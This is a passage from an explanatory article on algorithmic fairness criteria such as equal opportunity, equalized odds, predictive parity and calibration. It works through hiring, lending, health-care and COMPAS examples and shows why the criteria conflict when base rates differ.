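Suppose also that the employer considers an applicant worth hiring if they have at least a 45% chance of being qualified. If the employer applies that threshold to everyone, it selects the applicants in the top three rows. The true positive rate is then 90% in group A (54 of 60) and 80% in group B (24 of 30), so the employer doesn't satisfy equal opportunity.

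To satisfy it, the employer can give each group its own threshold:

1. Calculate each group's true positive rate at every possible threshold.
2. Find the pairs of thresholds, one for each group, that give the same rate.
3. Among those pairs, choose the one with the best results, given the cost of each kind of mistake.

With so few score levels, the employer can usefully match the rates only at 80% and 100%. The employer does better at 80%, with thresholds of 60% for group A and 45% for group B. Real scores usually have many more levels, so an employer can match the rates almost anywhere.

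Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two rates have to match across groups. Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold produces the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. With one fixed threshold per group, the employer can satisfy equalized odds only where the two groups' curves meet. They may meet only at the ends, where the employer selects nobody or everybody.

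The employer can also choose randomly between two thresholds. This lets it reach points on the straight line between them, and so any point between the curve and the diagonal, which represents pure guessing. It can therefore satisfy equalized odds at any point in the area that lies under both groups' curves. The best points are on the upper edge of that area, which follows whichever group's curve is lower.

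In the example, the employer does best with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups. A threshold of 60% gives these rates in group A. In group B, a threshold of 45% gives the same true positive rate with a false positive rate of only 22.9%, so the employer has to make worse decisions about group B on purpose. It can do this by selecting all 20 people who scored 70% and 25 people drawn at random from the 40 who scored 50% or 30%. On average, this selects 24 qualified people, as many as the 45% threshold does, but 21 unqualified people instead of 16.

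| Rule | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 45% | 90% | 80% | 45% | 22.9% |
| Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% | 30% | 22.9% |
| Equalized odds | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |

The method also works for a tool whose only output is yes or no. To make Tool 2 satisfy equalized odds, the employer could leave the tool's decisions about group A unchanged. In group B, the employer would keep a random 94% of the people the tool selects and add a random 24% of those it rejects. On average, the employer would still select 24 qualified people from group B, but the number of unqualified people selected would rise from 6 to 21.

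The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so an employer could not lawfully use separate thresholds for these groups if they were defined by race or sex.

### What the definitions cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They then imagined a lender that profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. For this lender, a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have paid. The researchers calculated the most profitable thresholds for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people under five rules:

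| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to get a loan than other non-defaulters. Equal selection rates reversed this. Equal opportunity removed the difference for less than a quarter of the cost of equal selection rates.

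Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, but the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group for which the scores worked worst. Equalized odds also made it slightly harder for non-defaulters of every race to get loans, although they are the people the definition protects.

The percentages assume an imaginary lender and count a default on any account. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but only about 2% would default on a given new loan. The researchers used the broader measure because it shows the difference between their two definitions more clearly. A lender concerned only with its own loans could face quite different costs.

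### Biased outcome labels

Both definitions use the outcome label as the truth. A widely used American health-care algorithm shows what can happen when it isn't. Health systems used it to find patients with complex needs, who would then get dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital.

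The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost, assuming that patients who cost more need more care. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in health care, as reasons for this gap. Because their costs were lower, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

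To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of those enrolled automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict, the researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions, a large improvement but much smaller than the one in the simulation.

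The researchers compared the health of patients with the same score and did not test for equal opportunity. A biased label would distort that test too. Suppose each group has 100 seriously ill patients, and 80 of the white patients but only 50 of the Black patients have high costs. An algorithm that selects 80% of the high-cost patients in each group, and nobody else, satisfies equal opportunity if the auditor uses cost as the label. It selects 64 of the seriously ill white patients and 40 of the seriously ill Black patients.

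Hardt and colleagues accept this limitation. They advise developers to choose a reliable label, and they regard their definitions as a way to find possible problems, not as proof that a tool is fair. Unreliable labels also affect definitions based on scores, since this algorithm's scores corresponded to similar costs in both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who reject equal error rates as a definition of fairness, agree that biased labels are perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

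Label bias is more serious for some labels than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider arrests for violent crime fairly reliable, because their racial distribution matches what victims report, but not arrests for drug offences, where police are more likely to arrest minority offenders. Sometimes a better label is already available. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares possible labels using a small sample. Its developers tested it on the choice between health-care costs and chronic conditions as labels, using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Such a method can help only if someone has recorded a better label.

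### Unequal error rates under one threshold

An employer can select qualified people at different rates in two groups even when the label is perfect, the scores are accurate, and a single threshold treats everyone with the same score alike. In the table of scores above, where all of this is true, an employer using a threshold of 45% selects 90% of the qualified people in group A and 80% in group B. Six qualified people in each group score only 30% and miss out, but they make up a tenth of the qualified people in group A and a fifth in group B. The employer also selects 45% of the unqualified people in group A and 22.9% in group B, mainly because 40 of the 70 unqualified people in group B score 0% and are easy to rule out.

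This is called infra-marginality. A common standard affects people at the margin, close to the threshold, whereas an error rate also counts people far above or below it. Error rates therefore depend on how risk is distributed in each group, and Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that unequal rates are weak evidence of discrimination. They also argue that equalizing the rates can be unfair. To achieve equal opportunity in the example, the employer rejects 12 people from group A who each have a 50% chance of being qualified and accepts 20 people from group B with the same chance.

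Some early test researchers would have called this discrimination. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, Robert Guion argued in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job have unequal chances of getting it. Sawyer and colleagues later described a choice between "equal selection for equal success" and "equal treatment for equal prediction". A qualified group B applicant who scores 30% can appeal to the first principle, and a group A applicant who scores 50% can appeal to the second.

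The same thing happens with real data. In the expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from a sample of about 15,000 American adults. The disease is somewhat more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%). If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 79% of Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of white Americans who don't. To equalize these rates, doctors would have to test some people at very low risk or leave some at higher risk untested. The researchers also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single threshold gives neither equal selection rates nor equal false positive rates.

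The objection is very convincing for screening, where doctors and patients want the same thing and one person's test doesn't prevent another's. It is less convincing for hiring, where applicants want the job whatever their score and rejection harms qualified applicants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also question whether equal error rates encourage institutions to collect better information. They used records from Broward County, Florida, to predict which defendants would be arrested for a violent offence. The predictions distinguished future offenders about equally well among Black and white defendants, but with the same detention threshold for both groups, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. When the researchers discarded information about Black defendants, that rate fell, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the predictions for Black defendants were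 barely better than guessing.

A court that had to equalize only false positive rates could therefore comply by basing its predictions about Black defendants on less information. Equalized odds would prevent this because it also requires equal true positive rates, and such poor predictions would detect far fewer of the Black defendants who go on to offend. This is an argument for the stricter definition, despite its disadvantage in the credit example.

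The employer can also achieve equal opportunity without rejecting anyone it would otherwise have hired. It can keep the 45% threshold for both groups, rather than raising it for group A, and also accept a random half of the people in group B who scored 30%. The true positive rate is then 90% in both groups. On average, the employer hires three more qualified people and seven more unqualified ones, so the burden falls on the employer, as Hardt and colleagues intended. But this works only if the employer can hire more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, each extra person from group B takes the place of someone in group A with a higher score.

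Better predictions reduce the conflict. If the employer could correctly give everyone a score of either 0% or 100%, a single threshold would also satisfy equalized odds. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart less from a single standard based on people's true probabilities. Most institutions can't come close to perfect prediction, so some gaps will remain. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) investigates how infra-marginality affects people's judgements of these gaps.

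### Why fewer people are qualified

Equal opportunity takes the number of qualified people in each group as given. Suppose group B would have had 60 qualified applicants, like group A, if the college had not refused to admit members of group B, but now has only 30. Tool 1 selects 24 of those 30. At the same true positive rate, it would have selected 48 of 60. The tool satisfies equal opportunity in both cases, even though the college's discrimination halved the number of qualified group B applicants selected.

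Discrimination can also work less directly. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites an essay by Arneson, who argues that equality of opportunity cannot deal with "stunted ambition". If the people around a girl persuade her that engineering is not for women, she may never train as an engineer, and an audit of engineering jobs will not count her among the qualified women whom employers rejected.

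Statistics on group, score and outcome can't show why groups differ. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two invented situations. In one, people get lower scores for belonging to a group, perhaps because the score uses the language they speak at home. In the other, the score depends only on income, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether people repay. They chose the numbers so that group, score and outcome are related in exactly the same way in both situations. Any test that uses only these three must therefore give the same result for both, though many people would object only to the first score.

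An employer can reasonably answer that it didn't run the college and has to choose among applicants as they are. This is a good defence of equal opportunity as a rule for a single employer, but it is less convincing from a government that runs both the colleges and the civil service. By the mid-1970s some test researchers thought fairness criteria were distracting from the question of how to compensate disadvantaged people. Petersen and Novick proposed openly weighing the benefits and drawbacks of selection, and counting a reduction in disadvantage as a benefit.

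The way employers select people may also affect how many become qualified. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a theoretical model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which separate thresholds encourage members of under-represented groups to invest in education and training, and eventually become unnecessary. If people respond this way, treating equal scores unequally could be justified temporarily. But the right size of the adjustment would depend on how much extra training it produced, so it would equalize true positive rates only by coincidence.

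## Predictive parity and calibration

Equal opportunity concerns the chances of qualified applicants. Predictive parity concerns the people on the shortlist, and requires the same share of them to be qualified in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Of the three tools, only Tool 2 meets this condition. With Tool 1, about 86% of the people selected from group A are qualified, compared with 63% of those selected from group B. A manager who knew these figures would have reason to trust its recommendations of people from group B less, even though qualified people in both groups have the same chance of being selected.

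Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use a stricter version that also requires rejected applicants to be equally likely to be qualified in each group. Tool 2 fails this version because 30% of the people it rejects from group A are qualified, compared with 8.6% of those from group B.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores. Among people with the score s, the outcome must be as frequent as the score says, whatever their group:

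P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) uses a weaker version that drops the final "= s" and only requires the groups to match. This suits tools that score people from 1 to 10, but some useless scores also meet the requirement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a score ranking everyone in exactly the reverse order of risk would pass.

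### Why neither guarantees the other

The scores in the previous section's table are calibrated within both groups. If the employer selects everyone who scores at least 45%, it selects 72 people from group A, of whom 54 (75%) are qualified, and 40 from group B, of whom 24 (60%) are qualified. Any other single threshold that selects people from both groups also leaves a gap between these percentages. Because the scores are calibrated, the share of selected people who are qualified equals their average score, and group A's average is higher because 30 of its members score 90% and nobody in group B does.

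A tool can also satisfy predictive parity with scores that are wrong. Suppose Tool 2 attaches a score to each person it selects:

| Score | Group A: selected | Group A: qualified | Group B: selected | Group B: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 27 (90%) | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Total | 60 | 48 (80%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |

The totals match, but in group B a score of 90% is too high and a score of 70% is too low. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the degree of miscalibration at each score as the difference between the groups' outcomes, which here is 10 percentage points at both scores. Predictive parity would fail if the employer had fewer places and took only those who scored 90%, because 90% of its recruits from group A would be qualified but only 80% of those from group B. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020)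 gives a similar hiring example, in which predictive parity holds at a threshold of 0.6 and fails at 0.75.

The two definitions coincide only when a score has just two values and the tool selects everyone with the higher one. In that case, the weaker version of calibration is the same as the stricter version of predictive parity.

### The appeal of a score that means the same for everyone

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) explains that calibration is appealing because a given score should be evidence for the same belief about a person whatever their group. Without calibration, someone who takes the scores at face value will misjudge at least one group, and someone who knows the scores are miscalibrated has a reason to consider each person's group when interpreting them.

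Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that in records from Broward County, women reoffended less often than men with the same score on COMPAS, the risk assessment used by the courts there. Fewer than half of the women who scored seven out of ten reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who detained everyone with a score of seven or higher would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released. Some judges reportedly mentally discount women's scores, and Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for men and women.

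Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, training a model only for accuracy produces scores that are close to calibrated within groups. A calibrated score is therefore little evidence that its developer tried to make it fair.

### Cleary's test and the outcome test

Psychologists checked college admissions tests for a property similar to calibration in the 1960s. In *Test Bias* (1966, published as a journal article in 1968), Cleary compared students' scores on the SAT, an American test, with their later college grades. A regression line gives the average grade to expect at each score. Cleary called a test biased if the line for all students together consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for one group. Calibration applies the same check to a yes-or-no outcome.

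Cleary studied Black and white students at three colleges. At two, the groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so the error was in their favour. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, later and larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. Robert Thorndike objected that such work treated college grades as a perfectly relevant and unbiased measure. Robert Linn first described predictive parity in 1973, but did not recommend it.

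Economists have used predictive parity to look for discrimination by people. Gary Becker's outcome test compares how often accepted applicants succeed across groups. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may have lent only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. The test needs no information about rejected applicants, which is a large practical advantage.

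However, infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading. The employer that used one threshold of 45% for everyone had better recruits from group A, so the test would wrongly suggest that the employer had demanded more of that group. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the test could give misleading results there too.

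Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a test that combines success rates with selection rates. It finds discrimination against a group only if its members are selected at a lower rate and those selected succeed more often. In the example, group A has both the higher selection rate and the higher success rate, so the test correctly finds no discrimination against it. Gaebler and Goel prove that a positive finding is correct if one group's share of the applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of success increases. This held approximately in their data from lending, education and criminal justice. They also applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, where it found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

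Profits offer another check on lenders that charge riskier borrowers more interest, because accurate pricing should make loans to each group about equally profitable. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019, estimating borrowers' race and sex from their names. The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. The platform was charging women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

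Miscalibration seems to explain at least part of this. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built one from the same data, leaving out race and sex as the law requires. Their score overestimated the risk that women would default and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and sex corrected both errors. It would also have raised the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points and reduced the rate for Black applicants by three, so calibration can hurt a disadvantaged group as well as help it.

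### A lender that scores by neighbourhood

An institution can also discriminate with calibrated scores by ignoring information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a lender that looks only at where applicants live, which resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to creditworthy minority applicants because of their neighbourhood. Suppose the 200 applicants in the running example want loans, and "qualified" now means that they would repay. They live in two neighbourhoods:

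| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North: applicants | 80 | 20 |
| North: would repay | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| South: applicants | 20 | 80 |
| South: would repay | 4 (20%) | 16 (20%) |

The lender gives everyone in the North a score of 70% and everyone in the South a score of 20%, then lends to applicants who score above 45%. The scores are calibrated within both groups, and the decisions satisfy both versions of predictive parity, since 70% of the borrowers in each group repay and 20% of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid. Yet the lender accepts 80% of group A and 20% of group B. It also rejects 16 of the 30 people in group B who would repay, compared with 4 of the 60 in group A.

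If the lender used the individual scores from the previous section with the same threshold, it would accept 72 people from group A and 40 from group B. Because it looks only at addresses, it rejects 22 people in the South who have a 50% chance of repaying, 20 of them from group B. It also accepts 10 people in the North, all from group A, who have a 30% chance. An auditor who relied on predictive parity would approve of this lender. The auditor would object to the lender that used individual scores, because its borrowers repay 75% of the time in group A and 60% in group B.

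Benger and Ligett note that a group's base rate equals μp + (1 − μ)q, where μ is the selection rate, p is the share of the selected who are qualified, and q is the share of the rejected who are qualified. When p and q are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates therefore equals the gap in base rates divided by p − q. In this example, that is 30 points divided by 0.5, or 60 points. The less a tool's decisions show about who is qualified, the smaller p − q becomes and the wider the gap in selection rates grows.

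If the neighbourhood lender earns $55 on each repaid loan and loses $45 on each default, it makes $2,500, compared with the $2,760 it would make using the individual scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard giving up this profit as a sign of discrimination, although a lender might make the same mistake through inexperience.

Ignoring information can also favour a group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a court that gives every white defendant the same average risk score, and 20% of defendants with that score reoffend. If the threshold for detaining white defendants is higher than 20%, the court releases all of them, including the most dangerous. The paper reports no evidence that institutions have done this on purpose.

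A calibrated score also inherits any bias in its outcome label, as the health-care algorithm did when it predicted costs instead of need.

### Whether fairness requires calibration

Defenders of calibration can accept these examples because they need not claim that calibration is enough for fairness. Hedden argues that it may be necessary but is "likely not sufficient", since fairness may also depend on an algorithm's inner workings, such as whether it uses proxies for group membership. On this view, a calibration test can reveal a problem but cannot show that the neighbourhood lender is fair. This is a good reply, but it means that an auditor has to check what information the lender ignored.

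Hu (2024) raises a deeper objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8 out of 10 to equal numbers of people from eight groups, defined by race, age and sex. The outcome occurs for 80% of both the Black and the white people, and for 80% of each age group, so the tool is calibrated by race and by age. But it occurs for 92.5% of the men and only 67.5% of the women. For Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a score of 8 could mean an 80% chance based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, or 70% based on all three.

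Checking more groups helps, but someone has to decide which ones to check. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because one can always define a group consisting of the people a tool got wrong. Hu concludes that calibration by race cannot guarantee that two people's scores mean the same thing. That seems right, but calibration can still be defended more modestly as a check on unfairness to people because of their membership in a particular group, which is Hedden's concern. Women, for example, have a complaint if a score overstates their risk, even if it also misjudges some of them for other reasons.

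Others deny that calibration is even necessary for fairness. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating it is unfair in some cases but not others. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that algorithms should be judged like ordinary hiring, where people do not assume that a lack of calibration is unfair bias. The online lender is a useful test of these views because it could apparently have corrected its scores only by treating applicants differently by race and sex. Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness to group membership if it conflicted with calibration, whereas American fair-lending law requires blindness.

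### Another meaning of "calibrated"

Some surveys, including one by Saxena and colleagues, use "calibrated fairness" for the different idea that each person's share should be proportional to their merit. Suppose a lender has $60,000 to divide between two applicants, one with an 80% chance of repaying and one with a 40% chance. If merit means the chance of repaying, then under calibrated fairness the first applicant gets $40,000 and the second gets $20,000.

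Statistical calibration only requires the scores of 80% and 40% to be accurate for each group, and does not determine how the money is divided. A lender with perfectly calibrated scores and a threshold of 45% would give the second applicant nothing. Another lender could divide its money in proportion to scores that overstate one group's risk. Survey respondents' preference for a proportional division is therefore a view about how to share money, and does not show whether they want scores to be calibrated within groups.

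## Why the definitions conflict when base rates differ

Tool 2 satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity, but it selects unqualified applicants from group A at 3.5 times the rate of those from group B. With base rates of 60% and 30%, any tool that satisfies both conditions has this ratio, however it is built, unless it selects no unqualified applicants.

### One equation for every tool

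The definitions conflict because of an equation, derived from the four counts, that Chouldechova uses to connect the error rates with predictive parity. For a group of N people with base rate p, let T be the tool's true positive rate, F its false positive rate, and V the share of selected people who are qualified.

1. The group has pN qualified members, and the tool selects TpN of them.
2. For every qualified person it selects, the tool also selects (1 − V)/V unqualified people. It therefore selects TpN(1 − V)/V unqualified people in total.
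3. The group has (1 − p)N unqualified members. Dividing the number selected by this figure gives the false positive rate:

F = T × p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V

For Tool 2, T and V are both 80%. The equation gives 0.8 × (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) = 30% in group A and 0.8 × (0.3/0.7) × (0.2/0.8) = 8.6% in group B, as in the table of the three tools. Only the middle term differs between the groups. It is the number of qualified people for each unqualified one, 1.5 in group A and 0.43 in group B, so group A's result is three and a half times group B's.

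The equation also shows why Tool 1 fails predictive parity. Rearranged, it becomes V/(1 − V) = p/(1 − p) × T/F. Tool 1 selects qualified people at four times the rate of unqualified people in both groups. In group A, it selects 1.5 × 4 = 6 qualified people for each unqualified one, but in group B it selects only 0.43 × 4 = 1.7. This means that 86% of the people selected in group A are qualified, compared with 63% in group B, as the table shows.

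The definitions conflict even when the gap in base rates is much smaller. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical test that detects 80% of the people who will have some outcome and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If the outcome occurs for 20% of one group and 30% of another, a positive result means a 50% risk in the first group and a 63% risk in the second. Making positive and negative results each carry the same risk in the second group as in the first would raise the second group's false positive rate to about 39%.

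Summaries of the conflict usually leave out an exception. If a tool never selects an unqualified person, V is 100% and F is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. For example, an employer who picks 30 of the 60 qualified people in group A, 15 of the 30 in group B and nobody else satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, despite rejecting 45 qualified people. The exception disappears under the stricter version of predictive parity, which also compares the people rejected, because 43% of those rejected from group A are qualified, against 18% from group B.

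### Which conditions can hold together

Once the base rate is fixed, T and F determine the selection rate, which is pT + (1 − p)F, and therefore also V. An employer can therefore choose only two numbers for each group, which is usually enough to make any two of the four quantities equal across groups, but not a third. The table shows one way of equalizing each pair in the running example.

| Equal in both groups | Selected from A: qualified + unqualified | Selected from B: qualified + unqualified | Errors among 200 | Still unequal (A, B) |
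|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false positive rates (Tool 1) | 48 + 8 | 24 + 14 | 40 | Selection rate 56%, 38%; qualified among selected 86%, 63% |
| True positive rate and predictive parity (Tool 2) | 48 + 12 | 24 + 6 | 36 | Selection rate 60%, 30%; false positive rate 30%, 8.6% |
| False positive rate and predictive parity | 16 + 4 | 28 + 7 | 57 | Selection rate 20%, 35%; true positive rate 27%, 93% |
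| Selection rate and true positive rate | 48 + 2 | 24 + 26 | 46 | False positive rate 5%, 37%; qualified among selected 96%, 48% |
| Selection rate and predictive parity | 24 + 6 | 24 + 6 | 54 | True positive rate 40%, 80%; false positive rate 15%, 8.6% |
| Selection rate and false positive rate | 30 + 4 | 27 + 7 | 44 | True positive rate 50%, 90%; qualified among selected 88%, 79% |

An employer can therefore combine equal selection rates with either equal opportunity or predictive parity, but each combination leads to different error rates in the two groups. With equal selection rates and equal opportunity, the employer in the table hires 26 people from group B who can't do the job and only 2 from group A. With equal selection rates and predictive parity, the employer rejects 36 of the 60 qualified people in group A and only 6 of the 30 in group B.

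A better tool would reduce the errors in every row, but even a perfect one would make at least 30 errors in the rows with equal selection rates. A perfect tool would make no errors under the other three pairs.

An employer using a real tool might equalize both selection rates and true positive rates by selecting people it knows are unqualified. Suppose it has the calibrated scores from the earlier example and selects everyone in group A who scores above 60%. Group A's selection rate is then 60%, and its true positive rate is 80%. The 40 highest scorers in group B include 24 of its 30 qualified members, so selecting them gives group B the same true positive rate. To match the selection rates as well, the employer could add 20 people from group B who score 0% and so would not change the true positive rate.

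Any three of the four quantities can be equal across groups only in special cases. Equal selection rates, equal opportunity and predictive parity cannot all hold if the tool selects any qualified people. If the employer selects the same share of each group, and the same share of those selected is qualified, then it selects the same number of qualified people per hundred applicants from each group. That number is a larger fraction of the 30 qualified people in group B than of the 60 in group A, so equal opportunity fails. Equal selection rates, equal false positive rates and predictive parity can all hold, but only if the employer selects no unqualified people, as when it picks 30 qualified people from each group.

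The remaining combination, equal selection rates with equalized odds, works only for a tool that is useless. If T and F are the same in both groups, the selection rates are p₁T + (1 − p₁)F and p₂T + (1 − p₂)F, where p₁ and p₂ are the base rates. Subtracting one from the other gives

difference in selection rates = (p₁ − p₂)(T − F).

For Tool 1, the difference is 30 points times 0.6, or 18 points. It can be zero only if the base rates are equal or if T = F, which means that qualified people have no better chance than unqualified ones.

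Bargh and colleagues prove the same result and use their invented bank to show that error rates can differ between groups even when selection rates are equal. In their example, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of younger workers would repay a mortgage on time. In one scenario, the bank preselects 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each group who would repay. But 460 of the 600 younger workers preselected would not repay on time, compared with 400 of the 1,800 experienced ones. In another scenario, the bank preselects 35% of each group and has the same false positive rate for both, but it preselects 80% of the younger workers who would repay and only 45% of the experienced workers who would.

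Bargh and colleagues note that such hidden gaps are a practical concern in the Netherlands, where the national human rights institute recommends comparing selection rates when assessing profiling algorithms but doesn't explicitly mention error rates. They conclude that an institution required to satisfy both equal selection rates and equalized odds would have to select people at random. However, it could satisfy equal selection rates and one of the two conditions of equalized odds with a tool that is still somewhat useful.

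### The same conflict for scores

A score has no true positive rate until somebody chooses a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore compare average scores. They consider three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- qualified people have the same average score in each group;
- unqualified people have the same average score in each group.

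Their short proof shows that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

1. If the scores are calibrated, ten people who score 70% have a total score of 7 and include seven qualified people. Adding up all the scores in a group therefore gives the number of its qualified members, so the group's average score equals its base rate, p.
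2. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups.
3. The average score of a whole group is (1 − p)x + py, so each group must satisfy (1 − p)x + py = p.

In the running example, this gives 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 for group A and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for group B. Doubling the equation for group B and subtracting the one for group A gives x = 0, so y = 1. This means every unqualified applicant must score 0% and every qualified applicant 100%.

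When the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help the employer tell who is qualified. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee that a set of scores will meet them. If the scores separate qualified from unqualified people better in one group than in the other, the averages will still differ between the groups.

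The calibrated scores in the earlier example show the size of the conflict. Qualified applicants average 73% in group A and 55% in group B, and unqualified applicants average about 41% and 19%. A qualified applicant from group B therefore scores lower on average than an equally able applicant from group A, although every score is accurate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. In the running example, an employer might tolerate a five-point difference between the groups in each of the two averages. Calibrated scores would then have to be far more accurate than those above, with qualified people averaging at least 93% in group A and 88% in group B.

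The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, including when a recruiter estimates each applicant's chances without a computer. Replacing an algorithm with human judgement therefore does not avoid the conflict.

An institution with calibrated scores can still satisfy equalized odds. People sometimes take the theorem to rule this out, but the theorem concerns the scores, while equalized odds concerns the decisions. The employer in the earlier example satisfied equalized odds by selecting partly at random in group B, without changing its calibrated scores. But its decisions failed predictive parity, since 80% of the people it selected from group A were qualified, compared with only 53% of those from group B.

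### The dispute over COMPAS

These results appeared during an argument about COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 arrests in Broward County, comparing people's scores with whether they reoffended within two years. It counted a score above 4 as a positive, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend, so a false positive harms the defendant.

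| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend but scored above 4 (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended but scored 4 or below (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, analysed the same data and "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion (equivant, *Response to ProPublica*). It argued that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high score indicated about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. In the data Chouldechova used, 59% of the white defendants who scored above 4 reoffended. Putting ProPublica's error rates into her equation gives about 63% for Black defendants.

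*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) points out that Northpointe's tables cover everyone above each possible cutoff, so they do not strictly demonstrate calibration, although writers often describe the company's defence that way. But COMPAS is also roughly calibrated. Chouldechova found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, and that predictive parity held at cutoffs of 4 or more. She also found that error rates differed between the two groups across the whole range of cutoffs, so ProPublica's result did not depend on its choice of 4, which some critics considered too low.

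Both calculations were right because the base rates differed, which made some gap in error rates unavoidable but did not determine its size. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, or 1.04 reoffenders per non-reoffender among Black defendants and 0.64 among white defendants. If COMPAS had satisfied predictive parity exactly and had given high scores to the same share of reoffenders of each race, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, or about 38% against 23%. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS gave high scores to 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended and only 52% of the white defendants who did.

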